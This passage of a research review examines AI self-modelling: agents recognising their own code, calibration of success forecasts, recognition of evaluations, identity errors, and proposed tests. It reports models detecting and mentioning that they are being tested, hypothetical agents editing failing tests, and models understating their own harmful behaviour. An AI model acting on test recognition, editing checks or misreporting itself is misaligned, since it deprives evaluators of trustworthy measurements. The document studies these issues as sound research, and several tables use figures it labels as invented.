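A good reply to the objection is that people learn about their own anatomy in much the same way. As Yudkowsky points out, you can remember a birthday party, but not your hippocampus encoding the memory. People know they have a hippocampus because scientists studied other brains and wrote down what they found. Someone who has read that the appendix is on the lower right side of the abdomen may go to hospital when they feel pain there, using a description of people in general to learn something about themselves.

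Self-knowledge can come from an outside description. A reader with a sore abdomen can learn about their own body from a description of human anatomy, because they know that they have a human body and act on that knowledge. This doesn't show that current coding agents have self-knowledge. An agent has the harder job of identifying which program it is running, since its archive may contain dozens of similar versions and someone may have changed the file since the agent started. A file path helps only if the agent understands that the path leads to its own code.

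Whether an agent recognizes code as its own would show up in how it acts later. Suppose an agent reads that a search tool returns only the first 50 matches, then later runs a search and gets exactly 50. If it knows that it is using the tool it read about, it should suspect that there are more matches and narrow the search. If it read the file as someone else's program, it may treat the 50 matches as the full list. A higher benchmark score can't distinguish these cases, so researchers would need to test directly whether the agent recognizes the code as its own.

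### Which parts of the gap this closes

Access to code can close most of the gap for the harness, provided the agent recognises the code and uses what it learns. If we count only the network as the self, the gap stays as wide as before.

Code is much less informative about behaviour, since most of an agent's habits come from the network. Records of past tasks can fill in some of the gaps. An agent's harness may contain no instruction to edit failing tests, but logs of ten tasks could show that it did so in six. The agent could then add a rule to its harness that blocks changes to test files. It would have found and controlled a habit without learning anything about the weights that produce it.

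An agent mostly can't see its network's internal states, because an ordinary harness records the network's input and output text but not its activations. Developers could add a tool that displays the activations, or let the agent build one, but the agent would still have to work out what they mean.

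## How self-knowledge has changed from one model generation to the next

To tell whether the self-modelling gap is widening or closing, researchers need to repeat the same measurement on systems from several dates. They have only a few series of measurements over time, and most of these combine studies that used different tests. The series cover how well a model knows in general terms what a model is, predicts its own success, recognises tests, and names its developer.

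In all of these comparisons, a later model could score higher without being any better at modelling itself. Later models have read more text about AI systems, and developers tell them more about themselves, both in training and in prompts.

### The Situational Awareness Dataset

Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) in 2024, and later studies keep reusing parts of it. Its seven groups of tasks, as described in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), require a model to state facts about itself, recognise text it wrote, tell whether it is in testing or in use, and follow instructions that depend on knowing what it is. One question asks which of two plans for persuading someone the model could carry out: replying thoughtfully to their messages, or relying on its charm, wit and beauty.

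Claude 3 Opus scored highest of the 16 models in the original study. It beat random guessing by a large margin, as the survey *AI Awareness* (2025) notes, but fell far short of people on some tasks. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A later model might therefore do better on SAD partly because it is better at answering questions.

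There seems to be no series of full SAD scores for the models of 2025 and 2026, only partial results. Geiping reports 42.4% for LFM2.5-8B, a small open model, but only on the tasks that were valid for it, so the figure isn't comparable with the original totals. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) and *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) use just 400 questions about telling tests from real use. In the second study, GPT-OSS-20B seemed much more aware with its default chat template (the formatting around each message) than with two alternatives, so two laboratories using different templates could get different results from the same model.

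The questions have also been public since 2024, so later models may have trained on them. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) checks for this by measuring how well a model predicts the wording of the questions.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison. It tested 18 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5, on the same questions. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and newer and larger models tended to do better. However, only three of the benchmark's 15 parts come from SAD, and the overall score also covers abilities such as understanding other people's beliefs.

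Scores on two parts that concern the model itself tended to fall as the overall score rose. In one, the model solved a problem and then listed which of the stated conditions it had used. The decline there looks like a real failure to keep track of its own work. The other measured how consistently a model answered questions such as "What is your favorite ice cream flavor?" when asked ten times. That decline matters less, since a model that always answers "vanilla" has no more self-knowledge than one whose answers vary.

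### Forecasts of success

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives an 80% chance of being correct are right about 80% of the time. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models were well calibrated when judging their answers to multiple-choice questions, and could learn to predict whether they knew an answer before seeing the options. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that training on human feedback then made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated. It adds that the probabilities inside a network and the percentages a model writes down don't measure the same thing. Most later studies use written percentages, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from 2022.

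In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from three families to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no trend. In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline paid tasks, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept only about half the tasks, which was the right proportion, but GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

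On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and models trained to reason at length were no better at forecasting than the rest. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became much less overconfident.

Agents from 2026 are still overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested three leading models on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested other models on TBLite, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

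| Model | Tasks | Time of forecast | Forecast minus actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | SWE-bench Pro | After the attempt | 73% − 35% = 38 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | After the attempt | 77% − 22% = 55 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | After the attempt | 61% − 27% = 34 points |
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | Before the attempt | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | Before the attempt | 22 points |
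| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | Before the attempt | 38 points |

GLM-5.2's smaller error isn't evidence of progress, because the tasks were different. Overconfidence also shrinks when a model gets better at its tasks. If a model always predicts an 80% chance of success and its success rate rises from 30% to 70%, its overconfidence falls from 50 percentage points to 10, even though its self-knowledge hasn't improved.

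A better measure is the chance that a model gave a higher forecast to a task it solved than to one it failed, with ties counting as half. The model that always says 80% scores 0.5 on this measure, the same as guessing, however good it becomes at the tasks. Barkan and colleagues also used this measure, and again only the Claude models seemed to improve. Those models started low, and most still scored below several GPT and Llama models.

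Even this measure partly reflects knowledge of which tasks are hard for any model. Blandfort and Pawar found that models mostly struggle with the same subjects, so a model may forecast its own results well from general knowledge of programming tasks, with little self-knowledge.

### Recognition of tests

In 2024, Claude 3 Opus speculated during a retrieval task that someone had inserted a piece of text as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) have since measured this kind of suspicion systematically in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a record from a test as more test-like than one from real use, so 0.5 again means guessing.

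Scores rose with each release in all three model families, from 0.76 to 0.88 to 0.89 for Anthropic, from 0.78 to 0.80 to 0.83 for OpenAI, and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google. These results are the closest thing to a proper series across generations. Some of Anthropic's rise may be due to model size, because its lowest score came from Claude Haiku 4.5 and its highest from the larger Claude Opus 4.6.

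The best model in a similar study from 2025 scored 0.83, but it judged different records and answered different questions. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that badly chosen questions can lower a model's score by up to 0.08, more than OpenAI's entire rise of 0.05. They chose the best questions for each model separately, so this problem mainly affects comparisons with other studies.

Recognising a test from a transcript doesn't require a self-model. A person who had read enough benchmarks could do it, and later models have had more benchmarks to read. A model learns about its own situation only if it applies this ability to the conversation it is having. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that asking a model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while answering.

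Researchers therefore also count how often models say, unprompted, that they are being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% within one experimental training run. Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each rise occurred during the training of a single model, so neither is evidence of a trend across generations.

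How often models mention being tested also depends on how much they write about their reasoning. Models that don't reason in writing mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of them. The rate doesn't always rise during training, either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the share of Olmo 3 7B's answers with at least a slight hint that it was aware of being tested was 0.5% after basic training, 3.7% after it learned to imitate good answers, and 2.5% after it learned from preferences.

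*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a model's abilities to recognise a test, act on that recognition and control it vary independently. A rising recognition score therefore doesn't show that models use more of the information they have about their situation.

### Errors about identity

Language models sometimes claim that another company made them. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists this as a kind of identity confusion, along with errors such as giving the wrong model name and claiming another model's abilities. Studies aren't comparable if they count different kinds of error or question models in different ways.

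In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer at least once, most often OpenAI. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) used a harder test that hid the question inside puzzles, stories and pictures and followed up on evasive answers. The share of conversations in which a model claimed a false identity fell from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for its successor, K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. MiniMax's newer model also improved on its older one.

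The test was the same for each pair, so the improvement is probably real. Krishna and Jain suggest, but have not confirmed, that the newer models did better because developers taught them more thoroughly who they are.

### What documentation can supply

A fact that a model learns from a document can still be self-knowledge, but improvement from this source depends on people continuing to write descriptions of models. It doesn't show that training increasingly produces self-models without these descriptions, which is the stronger form of the claim that the gap is closing.

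Training documents can most easily supply facts that people know before training ends, such as the developer's name. They can also describe public benchmarks, although a model still has to recognise a new test. They help least with a model's forecasts of its own success, because nobody can measure how often the finished model succeeds until it exists. Developers could then put its success rate in the prompt, but that would still not show whether it will solve the next task.

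The series fit this order fairly well. Identity errors fell sharply in the two clearest pairs, recognition of tests rose in all three families, and forecasts improved in only one of three families. Documentation may therefore explain much of the progress. Difficulty could also explain the order, since learning one company's name is much easier than predicting the outcome of a long programming task.

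### Growth in what there is to know

A fixed test measures the relative gap only for the facts it covers. It leaves out facts that became relevant after the test was written, such as what an agent's new tools do or how the agent divides work among copies of itself.

Suppose there are 100 relevant facts about an older system, a test covers all of them, and the system models 50 correctly. For a newer system there are 400 relevant facts, but the test still covers only the original 100. The newer system correctly models 80 of those and 60 of the 300 new ones. The test score rises from 50% to 80%, but the newer system correctly models only 140 of the 400 facts, or 35%. The relative gap has widened from 50% to 65%, and the absolute gap from 50 facts to 260. To keep the relative gap from widening, the newer system would have to model at least 120 of the new facts correctly.

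These numbers are invented, and nobody has counted the real ones. Whether the gap is measured in relative or absolute terms matters little for identity errors, because a newer model still has one name and usually one developer. In the models that improved, the gap for those facts has narrowed by either measure. The choice of measure matters more for forecasts, because agents now attempt many more kinds of task. If an agent can predict the outcome of the same share of a larger range of tasks, its relative gap hasn't changed but its absolute gap has grown.

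### Weights and internal mechanisms

No series of measurements tracks what models know about their weights or internal mechanisms from one generation to the next. For internal states, the closest is Lindsey's injection test on nine Claude models, in which only the two most capable did noticeably better than the rest. Researchers also have no common test, repeated over the years, of what robots know about their bodies or what agents know about their own code.

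Geiping tested how well a model could report its own routing, the choice of which sub-networks process each word, but only in a one-off experiment. After special training, LFM2.5-8B named the highest-ranked sub-network 62.8% of the time, compared with 3.1% for guessing and 19.0% for a table of the most common answers. Its score on the SAD tasks didn't improve (42.4% before, 41.5% after). A model can evidently learn a good deal about its internal states without learning more about its situation, so progress on SAD from one generation to the next doesn't show whether newer models also know more about their internal states.

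Nobody has measured whether models are falling further behind in knowledge of their own mechanisms. The claim that they are may well be right, but it is based on the growth of the networks and the lack of any training that would teach models such facts. Repeating the routing test on each new generation would be a start, although new models often have different numbers of layers and sub-networks, which changes how hard the questions are.

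## Tests that would tell a widening gap from a closing one

The routing test measures only one kind of internal state. The six tests below also cover behaviour, tools, code and the network's own mechanisms. Researchers have run several of them in some form, mostly to find out whether an ability exists rather than whether it is growing.

### Self-advantage

In the first test, researchers give a system and an outside predictor the same information about the system, such as its results on 200 tasks. Both then forecast its behaviour on new tasks. The difference between their scores is the system's self-advantage.

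The outside predictor should be as good at forecasting as the system is. This is hard to arrange, but two models can act as controls for each other if each forecasts the behaviour of both. These scores are invented:

| | Behaviour of X | Behaviour of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts by X | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Forecasts by Y | 0.55 | 0.45 |

X predicts both itself and Y better than Y does, and by the same amount, so its lead in predicting itself comes from being the better forecaster, not from self-knowledge. The models average 0.525 both when they forecast themselves and when they forecast each other, so the self-advantage is zero.

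The best-known version of this test is by Binder and colleagues. As van Duijn and colleagues describe it, they trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model on records of the first model's behaviour, and the first model predicted itself better than the second did. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran the test in both directions with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found no such advantage. Lindsey discusses the objection that an advantage may come only from the predictor's similarity to the model it predicts, as it seemed to when Llama described its own features. The outside predictors should therefore include a close relative of the model, such as its previous version.

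The scoring should also avoid giving credit for predictions that don't require self-knowledge. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) point out that a model can score 0.95 by always predicting "no change" if it changes its answer after only 5% of edits to a prompt. Their skill score therefore subtracts the score of the best fixed guess. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) scores only questions on which models differ, to exclude knowledge of which questions are hard for every model.

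Even a real self-advantage wouldn't show that the model has a description of itself. Singh and colleagues point out that Binder's model may have simulated its own response. A model asked for the second word of its answer can start working out that answer. This is harder when it is asked how often it gives in to pushback across hundreds of conversations, so questions about rates make a better test.

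### Updating

In the second test, researchers change the weights, a tool or the memory without telling the agent, and check whether its forecasts follow its new behaviour. Suppose an agent used to edit failing tests in 10% of tasks, and further training raises this to 50%. If its own estimate goes from 12% to 20%, it has followed

(20 − 12) / (50 − 10) = 20%

of the change. To measure speed, researchers can count how many tasks the agent completes before its forecasts have covered half the change. An agent that gives the right answer before it has done any tasks can't have learned it by observing its own behaviour.

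One control is an unchanged copy of the agent, whose forecasts should stay the same. Another is an outside observer who reads everything the changed agent does. If the observer's forecasts improve just as quickly, the agent may have learned about the change as anyone else could. A tougher control for changes to weights is an outside reader that gets the weight update, which the agent never receives as input. *Imprint Reader* (2026) studies how to turn such an update into a description, in words, of the facts and behaviour it changed.

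Researchers have run parts of this test. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make decisions using randomly chosen weightings of different features. The models then reported those weightings accurately, and they couldn't have found them in documentation because the weightings were random.

Models sometimes seem able to report their sampling temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), these reports follow the style of the text rather than the temperature. Researchers should therefore vary temperature and style separately.

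### Ownership

The third test shows whether an agent can recognise its own code or records and use what it recognises. Researchers give the agent five versions of a harness, one of which it is running. They remove names and file paths, and rewrite all five in the same style so that the agent can't pick the code that looks most like its own writing. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The versions differ in ways the agent can check. The search tool might return at most 50 matches in the agent's own version and have different limits in the others, so a single broad search would identify the right one. Researchers can then test, as in the earlier example, whether the agent narrows a search that returns exactly 50 matches. They can compare the results with those of two other groups of agents, one that is told which version is its own and one that never sees the files. Researchers can run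 the same test with logs of past work.

Researchers have tested whether models recognise their own writing, with conflicting results. Blandfort and Pawar cite two studies in which models did better than chance, and one in which ten models mostly failed. They also cite evidence that trained classifiers can identify which model wrote a text with high accuracy, so the text contains enough information to identify its author. To pass the full test, an agent must also use what it has recognised.

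### Causal use

To find out whether a network uses a pattern that matches a fact about itself, researchers disable the pattern and test the network on the same problems in two ways. In one test, it decides whether to attempt each problem or pass it to a colleague. In the other, it attempts them all. If the pattern is a self-model of the network's competence, disabling it should worsen the network's decisions about what to pass on but not affect its ability to solve the problems. As a control, the researchers also disable an unrelated pattern of similar size.

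Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, ran a test like this on small simulated agents. Disabling an agent's self-model left its task performance largely intact, but its confidence no longer indicated whether it was right. Phua had built the self-model into the agent, so the result shows what such a component can do but not whether ordinary training produces one.

For larger agent systems, *MetaCogAgent* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 6.8% when a fixed confidence level replaced the module agents use to assess their own abilities. This overall figure doesn't show whether the loss was confined to decisions that needed self-knowledge. *MIRROR* (2026) tests such decisions by checking whether models go ahead when confident and ask for help when unsure. It also found that models with well-calibrated confidence in single subjects failed to combine those judgements on tasks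 spanning several subjects.

### World-model content

The fifth test checks whether a learned world model contains anything about the policy. Researchers train the model on policy A's experience, then put policy B in control. If the model has learned how the world and the body work, its predictions of observations should remain accurate. The test should leave out actions that policy A never took, because A's experience doesn't show what follows them.

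The researchers also try to predict each policy's next action from the latent state, the model's internal summary of the situation. Success would be little evidence of self-modelling in a system like Dreamer. Its policy chooses actions from the latent state, so a network trained to predict those actions could simply relearn the policy.

A fairer version uses two policies that take their input directly from the sensors, and two world models, one trained on each policy's experience. All four process the same recorded situations. If each world model's latent state predicts the actions of the policy it learned from better than those of the other policy, each model probably contains something specific to its own policy.

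The theory behind this test is Baltieri and colleagues' distinction between predicting observations and predicting actions. Other researchers have tested the prediction of observations. Hafner and colleagues let a person take control inside Dreamer 4's world model, and He and colleagues tested MuZero's model with unfamiliar policies.

### Mechanism

The last test concerns how the network works. Researchers name a component, such as one sub-network in layer 12, and ask the model how its answer to a question would change if they switched that component off. They then switch it off and check. Since switching off one component often changes nothing, the model has to beat a baseline that always predicts no change, as well as an outside model given the same examples of earlier results.

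In a related test, Li and colleagues took the activations for a word in "Rome is the capital of", inserted them into "Paris is the capital of", and trained models to predict whether the next word would change and to what. The models received the inserted activations as part of their input, so the task didn't require knowledge of what a named component does.

Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, came closer with a small artificial system that disturbed its own parts, recorded the effects, and learned to predict the effects of disturbances it hadn't tried. Its average error fell from 0.034 to 0.015 as the number of pairs of parts it had tested rose from 4 to 56. As a control, Tomaszewski scrambled which result belonged to which disturbance. The average error was then 0.074, compared with 0.014 for the correct pairing, so the system had learned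 something about its particular parts.

Tomaszewski's system also chose better ways to reorganise itself when it used these predictions than when it ignored them. But it didn't do significantly better than a simpler method that used the recorded results directly, and it couldn't reliably identify parts that work only in combination. Such parts may be common in large networks.

### What each reading predicts

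| Test | Widening | Closing | Several gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-advantage | Stays near zero or shrinks | Grows | Grows for some kinds of behaviour only |
| Updating | Forecasts follow less of each change | Forecasts follow more of each change, and sooner | Forecasts follow changes to tools and memory but not to weights |
| Ownership | Agents guess, or don't use what they recognise | Agents recognise their own files and act on them | Agents recognise their code but can't tell what their network adds |
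| Causal use | Disabling the pattern has no effect, or harms all tasks equally | Harm is limited to tasks that need self-knowledge, and grows as systems rely on it more | This holds for some self-models only |
| World-model content | Surroundings only | The body, and increasingly the policy | The body but not the policy |
| Mechanism | No better than a fixed guess | Increasingly better than a fixed guess and an outsider | Still poor when the other tests improve |

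A single round of tests can show how large the gap is, but not whether it is growing.

### The comparison over time

To measure the direction, researchers should keep the boundary constant across generations and report separate results for the network and the whole agent system.

The test items should also stay the same, but later models may have trained on any that become public. Researchers can keep half the items secret, write new ones each year by the same method, and give the new ones to the old models too. If a newer model improves much more on the public items than on the secret and new ones, it probably trained on the public ones. Retesting requires old models that still run, so open-weight models are the safest choice.

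Two generations of a model aren't enough to show a trend, because the newer one would score higher half the time if scores varied only by chance. Under the same assumption, scores would rise steadily across three generations in one case out of six, and three unrelated model families with three generations each would all show such a rise in one case out of 216.

Each score also needs a noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect predictor could get. If a model gives in to pushback on 12 of 20 questions one day and 9 the next, no single forecast can match both results. Blandfort and Pawar estimated a ceiling for each model and behaviour, and excluded results that were too noisy to predict. They also had to exclude some leading models that never misbehaved in certain tests, because there was no variation to predict. If models keep becoming better behaved, the same items may stop producing variation,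 and researchers will need to test behaviours that still vary.

Finally, researchers need to measure how much there is to know about each model. Blandfort and Pawar's estimate of the share of behaviour specific to a model is a good start, as long as researchers compare every generation with the same group of other models. They should also sample what people use each generation for and record how much of that work the fixed items cover.

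### A mixed result

Suppose researchers follow this plan for three generations of a model and get these invented results. The scores are correlations with measured behaviour.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecasts of its own behaviour | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Outside predictor's forecasts of the same behaviour | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Self-advantage | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
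| Noise ceiling | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Share of the agent's work that the items cover | 80% | 40% | 20% |

Someone who thinks the gap is closing would point to the first row, where the newest model predicts its own behaviour twice as well. It can use those predictions wherever they came from, just as a person can plan better after reading that people in general underestimate how long work takes.

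Someone who thinks the gap is widening would point to the last row. The forecasts explain roughly (0.30/0.90)² = 11% of the reliable variation for the first model and (0.60/0.90)² = 44% for the third. If neither model can predict anything about the work that the items leave out, these shares fall to 0.80 × 11% and 0.20 × 44% of the total, or about 9% for both models. On that pessimistic assumption, the relative gap has not narrowed, because the explained share rose fourfold while coverage fell to a quarter of its earlier level, and any further fall in coverage would widen the gap.

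On the several-gaps position, the improvement comes from knowledge about AI models in general. Researchers can check this by separating behaviour that is typical of AI models from behaviour that is peculiar to the model being tested. Suppose models on average drop a correct chemistry answer in 40% of cases, and this one does so in 60%. If it forecasts 40% for itself, the forecast is right for the average model, and the 20-point error measures the gap in its self-knowledge. If the third generation's forecasts tracked such differences no better than the first's, the several-gaps position would fit best.

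On these numbers, the relative gap has narrowed for the behaviour that the items cover. Whether it is widening or narrowing overall depends on how well the model predicts the rest of its work. The numbers also don't show that the model has learned anything about itself that an outsider couldn't. The updating test would help here, because a general theory of AI models gives no reason to change a forecast after a silent change to one model.

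### What can spoil the tests

Developers can train models on the test directly. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve models' answers to questions about their own behaviour, and some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. Such improvement could reflect real self-knowledge, but it can also be narrow. Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama-3.3-70B to predict features of its next response, and its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but its forecasts of how it tends to behave across situations hardly improved (the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.19). Tests should therefore include kinds of question that no developer has trained on.

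Fine-tuning can also change the behaviour a model is learning to predict. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own bias towards answering "yes", the bias shifted by 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B and by 5 in Gemma-4-31B. A model can then accurately describe how it behaved before the training but not how it behaves now. Zeng and colleagues took most of their training answers from the original model because it was cheaper, and checked the effect of this choice with a separate run in which they updated the answers during training. To test self-knowledge, researchers need to measure the behaviour again after training.

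Training may also make a model more typical, and so easier for everyone to predict. After Llama's training, its self-reports about demographic bias improved by 0.22, but a forecast based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.13. Only the remaining 0.09 could be due to better self-knowledge.

Finally, developers influence how models talk about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar found that models gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On a test of tool misuse, every model predicted that it would never misbehave. A constant answer like this doesn't show what the model knows. Asking which of two situations is riskier helps somewhat, but it is better to observe choices, such as which tasks an agent agrees to do without supervision.

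Making a forecast can change how an agent behaves, since an agent that has just said it never edits failing tests may take more care not to edit them. Researchers should collect forecasts and observe behaviour in separate conversations, with no memory file shared between them.
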